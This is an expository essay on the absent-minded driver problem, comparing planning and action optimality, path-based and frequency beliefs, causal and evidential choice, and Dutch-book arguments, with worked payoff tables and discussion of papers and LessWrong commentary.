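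The driver may still doubt his own reliability, which could matter on a long road. Suppose that the first exit pays 1, all later exits pay nothing, and driving past all of them pays 2. With two exits, continuing is better if the probability that he continues at the other intersection is above 25%. With five exits, the probability of continuing at each of the others has to be above 56%, and with 15 exits, above 78%. A driver who expected to toss a fair coin at the other intersections should therefore continue on the road with two exits but exit on the road with five. Adding intersections makes the best strategy more fragile, as adding players did in laboratory experiments. But a driver who has concluded that he should continue should have no trouble doing so four times out of five, which is enough even with 15 exits.

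A driver who knows that his choices will match still doesn't know what they will be. Being sure that he exits everywhere is as consistent as being sure that he continues everywhere. The players in Hi-Lo have the same problem, even when each thinks the other is careful and intelligent.

The driver also has no labels that would let him take different roles at different intersections, as the fixed pairs did. Levati and colleagues had to make sure that their participants had none either. When the computer assigned the intersections at random, someone who continued on one appearance of a map and exited on the other would have received the average of the two exit payoffs. On the map with the original payoffs multiplied by ten, this average is 20, while the best plan gives 13⅓. This strategy required recognizing the map when it came up again, which few participants could do.

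When the order was fixed, participants used elapsed time as an imperfect way to tell a map's first appearance from its second. A map that appeared late in the session was more likely to be on its second appearance, and participants continued less often as the session went on. The driver in the problem has no clock, so he can do no better than the best strategy that is the same at every intersection.

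## Why the best strategy can look different from the road

On the road with payoffs of 7, 0, 22 and 2, the best strategy seems to depend on when the driver asks. In the bar, always exiting is worth 7 and tossing a fair coin at every intersection is worth 6.5. At an intersection, a driver who always exits still expects 7, but a driver who tosses the coin and has frequency beliefs expects 50/7, or about 7.14. The payoffs have not changed, and both drivers were already certain in the bar that they would come to an intersection.

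### Counting trips and counting decisions

Suppose a driver makes 1,000 trips and tosses a fair coin at every intersection. On average, his trips turn out like this:

| Where the trip ends | Trips | Payoff | Decisions per trip | Total payoff | Total, counting each payoff once per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 500 | 7 | 1 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Second exit | 250 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
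| Third exit | 125 | 22 | 3 | 2,750 | 8,250 |
| End of the road | 125 | 2 | 3 | 250 | 750 |
| All trips | 1,000 | | | 6,500 | 12,500 |

The driver collects 6,500, or 6.5 per trip. Suppose that at every intersection he could write down what the present trip will pay. He makes 1,750 decisions, so he would write 1,750 entries, which would total 12,500 and average 50/7, or about 7.14. This average is higher because a trip that earns 22 appears in his notebook three times, while a trip that earns 7 appears only once.

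Class sizes give a more familiar example. If a college has one class of 90 students and nine classes of 10, the average class has 18 students. But if each student reports the size of their own class, the average answer is 50, because 90 of the 180 students are in the big one. Both figures are correct, but the first is an average over classes and the second is an average over students.

The difference between the two payoffs follows a simple formula. Let n be the number of decisions on a trip and u its payoff, and write E for the average over trips. Then

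intersection payoff = E[nu]/E[n] = E[u] + Cov(n, u)/E[n].

The covariance, Cov(n, u), is positive if longer trips tend to pay more and negative if they tend to pay less. For the driver with the coin it is 1.125, and he makes 1.75 decisions per trip on average, so his payoff looks about 0.64 higher from the road than from the bar. A driver who always exits makes one decision on every trip, so his payoff looks the same from both. On the smaller road with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, the longer trips of a driver who continues with probability 1/4 pay only 0.5 on average, so his payoff falls from 0.875 in the bar to 0.8 at an intersection.

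A driver with a coin should expect 50/7 when he finds himself at an intersection, but that is a poor reason to prefer the coin, because the two strategies produce different numbers of decisions. Over 1,000 trips, the driver with the coin makes 1,750 decisions and the driver who always exits makes 1,000, and each strategy's figure is an average over its own decisions. The driver with the coin ends those trips with 500 less than the driver who always exits.

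Even a driver who received the trip's payoff again at every intersection would want to maximize his total, not his average per decision. He would do this by continuing with a probability of about 0.68. His average per decision would be lower than with a fair coin, but he would be paid more often.

### Two ways to spread probability along a path

Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, argued that the expected value of an absent-minded agent's problem, assessed partway through, is not well defined without further assumptions. They found no time inconsistency under some reasonable assumptions. Other assumptions support Piccione and Rubinstein's calculations, but Grove and Halpern argued that these assumptions also remove the appearance of paradox.

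They considered every pair consisting of a complete path and a decision point on it, such as "the trip ends at the third exit, and I am now at the second intersection". As Piccione and Rubinstein describe it, they compared two ways of assigning probabilities to these pairs:

- Take the path's probability before the start and divide it by the number of times the path passes through the information set. These are path-based beliefs.
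- Give every pair the full probability of its path, then scale all the numbers down so that they add up to 1. These are frequency beliefs.

For the driver with the coin, the two rules give these probabilities for where the present trip will end:

| Where the trip ends | Payoff | Path-based beliefs | Frequency beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 7 | 1/2 | 2/7 |
| Second exit | 0 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
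| Third exit | 22 | 1/8 | 3/14 |
| End of the road | 2 | 1/8 | 3/14 |
| Expected payoff | | 6.5 | 50/7 |

With path-based beliefs, the driver's expected payoff at an intersection is the same as it was in the bar. Every trip passes through at least one intersection, so reaching one doesn't rule out any destination or change the destinations' probabilities. Always exiting is still worth 7 and the coin is still worth 6.5, so the reversal disappears.

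Grove and Halpern showed the practical effect of the difference with an offer to buy the driver out. On the original road, a driver following his best plan would consider 4/3 a fair price for his trip while he is still in the bar. At an intersection he would refuse that price, because under frequency beliefs the trip is worth 1.6 to him.

Refusing can lower the driver's average payoff if the offer is a little higher. Suppose someone offers him 1.5 at every intersection to end his trip there. He gets 1.5 if he always accepts and averages 4/3 if he always refuses. But if he expects to refuse elsewhere, he does best to refuse here too, because at an intersection he expects 1.6 from refusing. Accepting one offer in ten would reduce his average to 1.32. Always accepting is also stable, since a driver who does so is certain that he is at the first intersection and cannot get more than 1.5 by going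 on. The original road had only one action-optimal strategy, and the offer adds a second. Again, the strategy that is better when judged from the bar is worse when judged at an intersection.

### The price of each rule

Philosophers have the same disagreement about the Sleeping Beauty problem, the starting point of *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern, 2006). Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads? "Thirders" say 1/3, because a third of all wakings follow heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she already knew that she would wake up. Frequency beliefs generalize the thirder answer, and path-based beliefs generalize the halfer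 answer.

Both rules have consequences that are hard to accept. Halpern describes a version in which the coin lands heads with probability 0.99, and tails leads to 9,900 wakings instead of two. Before she falls asleep, the woman is nearly certain that the coin will land heads. If she is a thirder, she wakes up nearly certain that it landed tails, even though she knew she would be woken either way. A halfer who learns that it is Monday should, by the usual rule for updating beliefs, raise her probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. This is especially odd if the researchers toss the coin only after the Monday waking, because she then assigns probability 2/3 to heads on a fair coin that is yet to be tossed.

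The driver's coin is in this position, since he tosses it after he arrives. On the road with three exits, a driver with a fair coin and path-based beliefs assigns a probability of 17/24 to being at the first intersection. Half of all trips end at the first exit, so if he is told that this is the first intersection, his probability that the coin will make him exit there is (1/2)/(17/24) = 12/17, or about 71%. With frequency beliefs, that probability would be 50%, but before being told where he is, he would assign only a 2/7 chance to this trip ending at the first exit, although half of his trips end there.

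Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, accepts the halfer's side of this bargain and argues that it dissolves the driver's paradox. He points out that the usual calculation on the original road relies on thirding twice. It puts the probability of being at the first intersection at 1/(1+p), and it assumes that, at the first intersection, the coin will make the driver continue with probability p. A halfer replaces these with 1 − p/2 and p/(2−p). If the driver takes it that he uses the same coin throughout, the probability that he is at the first intersection and exits there becomes

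(1 − p/2) × (1 − p/(2−p)) = 1 − p,

which is what he would have calculated in the bar. The other destinations also get their original probabilities, and the expected payoff at an intersection is again 4p − 3p², with its maximum at 2/3.

Schwarz also thinks action-optimality gives the driver too little information. It singles out the coin with a bias of 2/3 but doesn't measure how good the other coins are. In the bar, a fair coin is worth 1.25. At an intersection, by Aumann and colleagues' calculation, it is worth at least 1.5, whatever the driver expects to do elsewhere. Someone could therefore buy the coin from him in the bar and sell it back to him on the road at a profit.

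He also objects that the driver may lack a reason to follow the best plan. A driver who is sure that he will continue with probability 2/3 elsewhere is indifferent among all probabilities of continuing here. He knows that he will be equally indifferent at the next intersection, so it is unclear why he should be certain that he will continue with probability 2/3 there. The same problem arises for every randomized action-optimal strategy, including the fair coin on the road with three exits. It does not arise for a driver who always exits on that road, since he strictly prefers to exit.

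Even with path-based beliefs, an agent with imperfect recall can come to value its situation differently than it did at the start. In a second example, Aumann and colleagues describe a passenger who gives the end of the road a probability of 1/3 at the start and is certain to give it a probability of 1/2 later. No path in this example goes through the same information set twice, so the two belief rules agree, and the probability changes under both. Without absentmindedness, reaching a particular information set can rule out some paths even if the agent was certain to reach one such set or another.

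### Causal and evidential choice

To decide what to do, the driver needs both beliefs about where he is and a view about what his choice implies for the other intersections. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory by what one would expect to be true given that one performs it. The two differ when an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause.

Tewolde and colleagues apply this distinction to information sets. An agent who follows causal decision theory assumes that changing its choice now leaves its other choices unchanged. An agent who follows evidential decision theory assumes that if it changes its choice now, it makes the same change on every other visit to the information set, earlier or later. Both agents treat their behaviour at other information sets as fixed.

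For example, a driver who always exits on the road with three exits might consider continuing instead. If he reasons causally, he expects to exit at the second intersection and get nothing. If he reasons evidentially, he expects to continue at all three and get 2. The evidential driver doesn't think he can change what he did at an earlier intersection, but he takes his present choice as evidence of what he did there. The driver who arrives at 4/9 on the original road instead assumes that his choice applies at later intersections but not at earlier ones.

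Two belief rules and two decision theories give four combinations:

| Beliefs | Choice | Probability of continuing, original road | Probability of continuing, road with three exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Causal | 2/3 | 0, 7/30 or 1/2 |
| Path-based | Evidential | 2/3 | 0 |
| Frequency | Evidential | about 0.53 | about 0.495 |
| Path-based | Causal | about 0.74 | 0, about 0.33 or about 0.52 |

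Frequency beliefs with causal choice give the action-optimal strategies. With path-based beliefs and evidential choice, the driver maximizes the payoff he calculated in the bar, so he always exits.

With frequency beliefs and evidential choice, the driver maximizes the intersection payoff. On the road with three exits, this is

(7 − 7p + 66p² − 60p³)/(1 + p + p²).

The expected payoff per trip peaks near p = 0.495, slightly above 50/7, where the strategy is worth about 6.5. This strategy is not action-optimal, because the weighted total that determines whether to continue is positive there, at about 0.08. A driver who controlled only his present choice would therefore continue for certain.

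The values for path-based beliefs with causal choice apply when the driver uses path-based probabilities for where he is and the coin's ordinary chances for what happens next. On the original road, this combination makes him abandon the best plan. If he plans to continue with probability 2/3, he also assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection. Compared with exiting, continuing would gain him 2 there and lose him 3 at the second, so he expects to do 1/3 better by continuing for certain than by exiting.

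In the two combinations that agree with the best plan, the driver counts each consequence the right number of times. With causal choice, he treats his choice as a single event whose consequences occur once per decision, so he should use frequency beliefs, which weight situations by how often he decides in them. With evidential choice, he treats his choice as covering the whole trip, so its consequences occur once per trip and he should use path-based beliefs, which weight whole trips. If he combines frequency beliefs with evidential choice, he gives long trips too much weight, because he multiplies each trip's weight by its number of decisions and then also assumes that each decision covers all of them. If he combines path-based beliefs with causal choice, he gives long trips too little weight.

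Tewolde and colleagues credit Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) with showing that every planning-optimal strategy is stable under path-based beliefs with evidential choice, and that every strategy stable under that combination is also stable under the other sound combination, frequency beliefs with causal choice. The converse of the second result fails on the road with three exits, where 7/30 and 1/2 are stable only for the causal driver.

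An evidential agent can still get stuck with a worse strategy if it has more than one information set. In a slightly simplified example from Tewolde and colleagues, the agent gets 5 for playing L, R and X in that order, 1 for playing R and then Y, and nothing otherwise. It can't tell its choices between L and R apart, but it recognizes the choice between X and Y. Choosing L and R with equal probability and then playing X is worth 1.25, which is better than the 1 it gets from playing R and then Y. But if it expects to play Y, it should always play R, and if it always plays R, it should play Y. Evidential reasoning links only the choices within an information set. The driver avoids this problem only because his road has a single information set.

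### What bets can show

A common test of beliefs is whether someone who acts on them would accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Such a set is called a Dutch book, or a Dutch strategy if the bets come at different times. In 2010, the philosopher Ray Briggs used this test to link each answer in Sleeping Beauty to a decision theory. Thirders avoid the sure loss if they follow causal decision theory, and halfers avoid it if they follow evidential decision theory.

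Aumann and colleagues suppose that the passenger, whose car exits with probability 1/2 at each intersection, can buy a $30 lottery ticket with a $100 prize at the start and at each intersection. At the start, his chance of winning is 1/4, so he expects to lose $5 and should refuse. At an intersection, frequency beliefs give him a 1/3 chance, so he expects to gain $3.33 and should accept.

He is right both times. If he buys at every intersection, he holds one losing ticket on half of his trips, two losing tickets on a quarter, and two winning tickets on the remaining quarter, for an average gain of $5 per trip. Frequency beliefs count the longer trips twice, which is correct here because he buys two tickets on them. But on the road with three exits, a trip to the third exit pays 22 only once, however many decisions he makes on the way.

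The four combinations give the passenger different opinions about the highest price worth paying at an intersection:

| | Causal choice | Evidential choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequency beliefs** | $33.33 | $40 |
| **Path-based beliefs** | $25 | $33.33 |

He breaks even at a ticket price of $33.33. With frequency beliefs and evidential choice, he would buy tickets at $35 and lose an average of $2.50 per trip. A bookmaker can make this loss certain by offering him another bet before the start. The bet pays him $32.50 if the car takes the first exit and $67.50 if it takes the second, and costs him $132.50 if the car reaches the end. It is fair at the start, so he should be willing to take it. Together with the tickets, it leaves him exactly $2.50 poorer on every trip.

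With path-based beliefs and causal choice, he makes the opposite mistake. He thinks a ticket is worth $25, so he would sell tickets to the bookmaker for $30 each and lose an average of $5 per trip. A suitable bet at the start would again make the loss certain.

These arguments show that neither belief rule is safe or unsafe by itself, but they are less helpful for choosing among several stable strategies. A driver with frequency beliefs who reasons causally prices the tickets correctly, but he may still toss a coin on the road with three exits. If he expects to do so, he should be willing in the bar to sell the trip for 6.6. The buyer could then exit at the first intersection and collect 7 every time. The driver loses the difference because of the equilibrium he is in, and he could avoid this loss without changing his beliefs or decision theory.

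### The case for 0.53

Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, reject the assumption, made in most of the debate, that the driver learns nothing when he reaches an intersection. They offer two models in which he learns something.

In one of them, the driver doesn't know how absent-minded he is. He may be absent-minded at neither exit, one or both, and where he is absent-minded, he drives past the exit without noticing it. When he notices an exit, he learns that he isn't absent-minded at both. This removes the conflict between the plan and the action, because if he had been absent-minded at both exits, he would have ended up at the motel whatever he planned. But this version changes the story, since the original driver notices every exit and forgets it afterwards.

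Their other model keeps the original story and adds time, with three destinations and two periods making six possibilities. In the second period, the driver is either at the second exit or, if he turned off at the first, in the disastrous area. They treat both periods as equally likely for each destination. When the driver sees an exit, he can rule out being in the disastrous area. Standard updating then gives a probability of 1/(1+p) that he is at the first intersection, the same as counting arrivals. He picks the p with the highest expected payoff, letting his beliefs change with p, and gets a p of about 0.53.

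Milano and Perea support this with a theorem about bets. The driver bets on whether he will avoid the disastrous area, once before he starts and again at every exit he reaches. They prove that he is safe from a sure loss only if his odds on avoiding the area double when he sees an exit, which is what their method of updating implies. The doubling makes up for the extra bet he places on trips that go past the first exit.

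The theorem is a good argument for frequency beliefs, but a weaker one for continuing with probability 0.53. When the driver evaluates a bet at an exit, Milano and Perea have him reason causally and consider only the present bet, because he doesn't control his decision at the other exit. But when he chooses p, he evaluates each value as if he used it at both exits. If he considered only his present choice of p, he would arrive at 2/3. If he evaluated each bet as if he made it at both exits, he would overpay, like the passenger who buys tickets at $35. Milano and Perea say that their solution doesn't depend on evidential decision theory, but they maximize the same expression as an evidential driver with frequency beliefs would.

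Schwarz mentions that one could easily exploit a driver who changes his mind like this by charging him to switch coins. In the bar, he would pay up to about 0.06 to exchange a coin with a bias of 0.53 for one with a bias of 2/3. At an intersection, he would pay up to about 0.07 to get the old coin back. If he makes both trades, he ends up with his original coin and less money. He could foresee this and refuse the exchange in the bar, but then he would leave with a coin he considers worse.

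Milano and Perea accept that the driver's preferences change but deny that this makes him inconsistent. In their view, a driver who must fix his strategy in advance should choose 2/3, and one who can choose on the highway should choose 0.53. They argue that in the bar he has no reason to defer to what he will think "later", because he cannot recognize the relevant moment when it comes. If he knew that he was at the first exit, he would continue. This explains how a reasonable person could have different opinions at different times, but the driver who acts on the later opinion still averages about 1.28 per trip instead of 1.33.

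Rabinowicz (2003), in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, agrees that the driver evaluates his strategy differently once he is on the road, but doesn't think this gives the driver a reason to abandon it. As Milano and Perea describe Rabinowicz's argument, the driver at an intersection realizes that he may already have passed the first exit, in which case he can no longer carry out the whole strategy. When he calculates his payoff there, he is therefore answering a different question from the one he answered in the bar. Rabinowicz's conclusion is close to that of Aumann and colleagues, though his argument is somewhat different.

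### What the driver should compare

The rule "follow the stable strategy with the highest payoff" is incomplete unless it specifies how to measure the payoff. On the road with three exits, a driver following this rule always exits if he uses the planning payoff, or the intersection payoff with path-based beliefs. If he uses the intersection payoff with frequency beliefs, he tosses a coin. If he drops the stability requirement and maximizes the intersection payoff with frequency beliefs, he chooses 0.495, but he would want to abandon it when he considered his present choice alone.

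A driver who cares about what he earns over many trips should use the planning payoff. He doesn't earn the 12,500, which comes from counting a trip's payoff once for each decision in it. Someone who prefers the coin at an intersection would have to explain why trips with more decisions should matter more.

This doesn't require the driver to give up frequency beliefs. When he checks whether a strategy is action-optimal, he uses the same probabilities for where he is whether he considers exiting or continuing, so a long trip gets no advantage from appearing more than once. The problem comes from comparing 50/7 with 7, because each figure uses the beliefs of a driver who follows a different strategy. The test for action-optimality doesn't make that comparison. If several strategies pass, he can rank them by their payoff per trip, which he can calculate at an intersection as well as in the bar.

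## The objection that the driver would simply take the best stable strategy

If the driver can calculate the payoff per trip at an intersection, he may not need to have chosen a strategy in the bar. He could work out the best plan there and then carry it out. Wei Dai suggested this in the 2009 LessWrong post. In 2021, dadadarren went further and argued that if the driver is free to take the best stable strategy, there must be something wrong with the probabilities he uses on the road.

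### Recomputing the plan

Wei Dai's post lists several properties of action-optimality. It is more complicated than the calculation in the bar and, unlike that calculation, requires a probability of being at the first intersection. Inferior strategies can be action-optimal, and if the driver has no coin, there may be no action-optimal strategy. Recomputing the best plan at each intersection avoids these difficulties.

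Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai favours, tells an agent to do this. The agent considers policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation it might face, and calculates what each policy is worth from the start, rather than asking which act is best given its present beliefs. It then does what the best policy prescribes for its present situation. All the driver ever knows is that he is at an intersection, so his situation is always the same and his policy is a single probability p. He finds the best p with the same formula as in the bar.

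On the original road, a driver without a coin has to resist the temptation to exit just this once. An updateless driver continues, because a policy of exiting yields 0 on every trip. According to Arbital's online reference entry *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, people who favour updateless theories find it strange that the reasonable choice could differ from the best policy, or that the driver should need a different line of reasoning to reach it.

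The two approaches can also give different answers when the driver does have a coin. Schwarz complains that action-optimality is no help to a driver without a coin of the right bias. Suppose the driver has only a fair coin and time for one toss at each intersection. The planning payoffs are 0 for always exiting, 1.25 for tossing the coin and 1 for always continuing, so an updateless driver tosses the coin. But the weighted total on this road is 4 − 6q. If he expects to toss the coin at the other intersection, the total is 1 and he should continue for certain. If he expects to continue there, the total is −2 and he should exit, and if he expects to exit there, it is 4 and he should continue. None of his three strategies is action-optimal. The proof that the best plan is always action-optimal requires that he can adjust p slightly in either direction, which he can't do with one fair coin.

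### Information that arrives on the way

A commenter called Perplexed later defended Aumann and colleagues against Wei Dai, arguing that they never abandoned the best plan. Perplexed said they only explained how a driver should reason at an intersection if he insists on reasoning there, and used the road with three exits to argue that the best plan is superior even when another stable strategy seems to yield more.

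Wei Dai instead read them as wanting the driver to find the best plan before starting and remember it, then work out the stable strategies at each intersection and pick the one that matches the plan. This gives the same result as just following the plan, so the work at the intersection seems unnecessary.

Aumann and colleagues' paper supports both readings. They say the decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage. But they also expect a driver who arrives without a plan to find his problem difficult, and the problem would be easy if he could recompute the plan.

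Perplexed then suggested that recomputing could fail if the driver learned something after the start. In this example, he first comes to a junction where a billboard shows the day's menu at his favourite restaurant. If it offers chile, he turns towards the restaurant, and if it offers enchiladas, he turns towards a pizzeria. Each road then has two exits, and all four look alike. Perplexed claimed that once the driver has acted on the menu, he should use the action-stage analysis instead of recomputing from the start, but said this was only a sketch and might be wrong.

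New information doesn't cause the trouble that Perplexed expected, because a policy already includes a response to everything the driver might learn. A simple example comes from *The absent-minded variations*, a short story whose narrator wakes up in one version of the driver's problem after another. The payoffs are the original ones, but at the first intersection the narrator sometimes sees a notice identifying it, and he never sees this notice at the second. If he sees it, he should obviously continue.

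Suppose that the notice appears on half of all trips, and let p be the probability that he continues when he doesn't see it. He gets past the first intersection with probability (1+p)/2 and can then expect 4 − 3p, so the policy is worth

(1+p)(4−3p)/2,

which is largest at p = 1/6. The action-stage test gives the same answer. Without a notice, he is at the first intersection on half of his trips, where continuing gains him 4 − 3q. He is at the second on a fraction (1+q)/2 of his trips, where continuing costs him 3. The weighted total is (1 − 6q)/2, which is zero only at q = 1/6.

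Perplexed made a better point by mentioning subgame perfection, Reinhard Selten's requirement that a plan should make sense even in parts of the tree that it never reaches. Suppose the driver can stay at a hotel next to the bar for a payoff of 3. His best plan is to stay, and what he plans to do on the highway then makes no difference to his expected payoff. So "stay here, but always exit if I am on the highway" is as good as any other plan that keeps him at the hotel. But if he sets out by mistake, this plan takes him to the disastrous area. Action-stage reasoning would reject it, because the only stable strategy on the original road is to continue with probability 2/3.

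An updateless driver could avoid the problem by allowing for a small chance that he will set out by mistake. This would also work on the smaller road with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, where action-stage reasoning isn't enough. Always exiting is stable there, so a driver who had carelessly planned to exit would have no reason to change his present choice. If he had allowed for the mistake when he made his plan, he would have planned to continue.

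### dadadarren's argument

dadadarren accepts that the driver should follow the best plan but rejects the explanation that Aumann and colleagues give. The argument concerns the road with payoffs of 7, 0, 22 and 2, and runs as follows:

1. When separate people play a coordination game, it is quite plausible that each of them will pick the stable outcome with the highest payoff.
2. A single driver should be able to do the same. It is ad hoc to say that his absentmindedness prevents it.
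3. At an intersection, tossing a fair coin has the highest payoff of the three stable strategies, 50/7 compared with 7 for always exiting. The driver should therefore toss the coin.
4. But tossing the coin is a mistake. Even if the driver does it at every intersection, he averages only 6.5 per trip.
5. The mistake must come from the figure of 50/7, and therefore from the probabilities of being at the first, second or third intersection that went into it.

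Probabilities of this kind, about where one is or what time it is, are called self-locating. dadadarren thinks they are not valid at all. On this account, we understand "here" only from our own point of view, so "here" was not drawn from any set of places and there is nothing to base a probability on. The planning payoff is then the only legitimate one, and the driver should keep to his plan because he learns nothing new at an intersection.

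In the comments, dadadarren added that the intersection payoff doesn't affect the final decision even if one follows Aumann and colleagues. The best plan is always among the stable strategies, and Aumann and colleagues tell the driver to choose it whatever it seems to be worth at an intersection. This is a fair point about the figure of 50/7, but not about the probabilities, which Aumann and colleagues also use to work out which strategies are stable.

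The argument goes wrong when it moves from separate people to the driver with the coin. JBlack, another commenter, described a version in which three people are randomly assigned to the intersections, one at each, and all receive the trip's payoff. Each gets 7 if they all always exit, but an average of 6.5 if they all toss coins. So if they pick the best stable outcome, they will all exit, even though they have no plan and can't talk to each other. The comparison with other people doesn't support tossing the coin, so the driver can accept the comparison without being led into a mistake.

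### JBlack's lottery

JBlack agreed with dadadarren that the driver shouldn't toss the coin and that he can coordinate with himself without having made a plan. They disagreed about the figure of 50/7. JBlack thought it was meaningful, but as the answer to a question about a different problem, in which a lottery selects a new driver for every intersection the car reaches and each selected driver receives what the trip pays.

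JBlack's example is a road with 1,000 intersections. The first exit pays $100, the second pays nothing and every later one pays $101. Driving past all of them pays nothing. A single driver who always exits gets $100. If he exits with probability 2% at each intersection, he averages $99, because he sometimes takes the second exit and a later exit pays only a dollar more than the first. In the lottery, the selected drivers average $100.92 if they all exit with probability 2%, and $100 if they always exit. JBlack concluded that the 2% strategy is better than always exiting in the lottery but worse for the absent-minded driver.

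This is correct, but the reason is that exiting with probability 2% gets about fifty times as many entrants paid as always exiting, not that the averages are $100.92 and $100. Suppose that 1,000 people enter the lottery. If everyone always exits, only one person is selected, so an entrant can expect 10 cents. If everyone exits with probability 2%, the car reaches about 50 intersections on an average trip, and an entrant can expect about $5.05.

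On the road with three exits, people in the lottery would be misled if they judged strategies by the average among selected drivers. If three people enter, each can expect 2.33 when everyone always exits, 4.17 when everyone tosses a fair coin, and about 4.63 when everyone continues with probability 0.68, which is the best they can do. Yet the selected drivers average only about 6.5 with this last strategy, compared with 7 if they always exit.

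The right figure to compare would be 50/7 if the driver recorded the trip's payoff at every intersection and, after many trips, received a single entry drawn at random. He should then continue with a probability of about 0.495, which gives the highest average per entry. The average is already falling at 1/2, with a slope of about −0.16, so JBlack was wrong to think that Aumann and colleagues had chosen the payoffs to put the peak exactly there.

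JBlack also pointed out that it is odd for a driver who intended always to exit to switch to the coin at an intersection because it seems to be worth 50/7. That figure applies to someone who has been tossing the coin all along and so might already have passed an exit. A driver who has always exited until now must be at the first intersection, where he can expect only 6.5 if he starts tossing the coin. So he can justify the switch only by assuming that he has already made it. dadadarren answered that the driver may never have made a plan, so he might calculate the coin's value before anything else. That is true, but then he doesn't know what he did at earlier intersections, so he can't assume he was tossing a coin.

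### Are self-locating probabilities to blame?

dadadarren says that the driver could never realize or verify a payoff of 50/7. He couldn't collect it as his average per trip, but he could verify it as an average over decisions. A commenter called Measure did something similar by simulating the original road many times with p = 4/9. The driver made 9/13 of his decisions at the first intersection. The trips paid an average of 32/27 when he decided there and 8/3 when he decided at the second. Weighted by how often he was at each intersection, these figures give an average of about 1.64, compared with 1.19 per trip. Measure thought this average was simply not the one to maximize.

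One can test the diagnosis by keeping the self-locating probabilities but making the number of decisions the same under every strategy. In one episode of *The absent-minded variations*, a person who exits at the first intersection of the original road wakes at another place that looks just the same, where his choice has no effect, so everyone makes two decisions. The narrator still has to assign probabilities to the places he might be, but the strategy that maximizes his expected payoff is 2/3, the same as in the bar.

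Suppose we change the road with three exits in the same way, so that a driver who takes the first exit passes two more intersections that make no difference, and one who takes the second exit passes one more. Every trip now includes three decisions. A driver who decides by tossing a fair coin assigns probability 1/3 to being at the first intersection, 1/6 to the second, 1/12 to the third, and 5/12 to one that makes no difference. He expects 6.5 from the coin, while a driver who always exits expects 7. The reversal has disappeared, although the driver knows no more about where he is, so it must have come from comparing strategies that lead to different numbers of decisions, and not from the self-locating probabilities alone.

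Rejecting these probabilities would still leave the driver with several stable strategies. The test for action-optimality uses the weights 1 : q : q², which can be read as the fractions of trips that reach each intersection. Always exiting, continuing with probability 7/30 and tossing a fair coin would all still pass. If dadadarren is right, the driver has no intersection payoff to rank them by, but he would still have to explain why he follows one rather than another.

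dadadarren also appeals to an example by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum. In this version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, the researchers toss the original coin on Monday after the first waking, and toss a second coin on Tuesday that has no consequences. When the woman wakes, what is the probability that today's coin will land heads? With path-based beliefs, she gives probability 1/2 to its being Monday with the original coin about to land heads, and 1/4 to its being Tuesday. She therefore gives today's coin a probability of 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, though it is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. dadadarren concludes that "today" is not something to which one can attach a probability.

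But Titelbaum's example is a problem only for path-based beliefs. Frequency beliefs give 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, the correct answer for a fair coin. The figure of 50/7 comes from frequency beliefs, so the example doesn't show what is wrong with that figure.

### The objection on the smaller road

dadadarren's complaint about absentmindedness doesn't depend on this diagnosis, and it is most convincing on the road with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2. Always continuing is best there by both the planning payoff and the intersection payoff, so the driver needs no theory of self-locating probability to see which strategy he should prefer. It is hard to believe that he would exit at the first intersection just because he never stopped at the bar to decide otherwise.

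The disagreement is about a driver who has no plan or a bad one. If he has a bad plan, Aumann and colleagues would have him carry it out. Whether this is good advice depends on how often he reconsiders.

Suppose that at each intersection the driver reconsiders his bad plan with probability r and otherwise follows it out of habit. If he continues whenever he reconsiders, he continues at each intersection with probability r, and his average payoff is 1 − r + 2r². This exceeds the bad plan's payoff of 1 only if r is above 1/2. A driver who reconsiders at every intersection gets 2 by continuing and would get only 1 by following the advice. A driver who reconsiders only one time in ten would average 0.92 if he continued each time, so he does better to keep to the plan.

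The old problem returns for a driver who reconsiders between 25% and 50% of the time, because he has two stable ways of responding when he reconsiders, and the one that abandons the bad plan is worse. If r = 0.4, for example, and he expects to continue whenever he reconsiders, the weighted total is 4(0.4) − 1 = 0.6, so he does best to continue now as well. But this habit is worth only 0.92 per trip, while exiting every time is worth 1.

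The objection therefore holds for a driver who thinks everything through at every intersection, as most of the literature assumes. The advice to carry out a bad plan makes more sense for an employee whose colleagues are probably still following that plan.

### From choosing an equilibrium to choosing any probability

If the driver can choose among the stable strategies because he will reach the same conclusion at every intersection, it is hard to say why he should consider only the stable ones. His choice of 0.3 or 0.8 would be matched everywhere too, just like his choice between 0 and 1/2, so he could treat every p as available and pick the best.

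Aumann and colleagues meant to exclude this way of reasoning when they said that the driver determines his action only at the intersection where he is. If he reasons this way and judges by the intersection payoff with frequency beliefs, he will depart from the best plan even on the original road, where only one strategy is stable.

| What the driver chooses, and by which payoff | Payoffs 0, 4, 1 | Payoffs 1, 0, 2 | Payoffs 7, 0, 22, 2 |
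|---|---|---|---|
| Best stable strategy, planning payoff | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Best stable strategy, intersection payoff | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Best p of all, planning payoff | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Best p of all, intersection payoff | about 0.53 | 1 | about 0.495 |

One could argue that the driver chooses only among the stable strategies because he can't expect himself to follow any other. On the road with three exits, a driver who expected to use 0.495 at the other exits would continue for certain at this one. He knows that he would reason the same way at every exit, so he can't rely on using 0.495.

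The driver's reasoning is inconsistent. When he selects a stable strategy, he assumes that he will make the same choice at every exit, but when he considers departing from 0.495, he assumes that he would depart at only one. If he continued for certain whenever he reasoned this way, he would drive past every exit and get 2. Piccione and Rubinstein raised a similar difficulty in 1997 when they asked what justifies a rational decision maker in behaving as though he consisted of independent agents.

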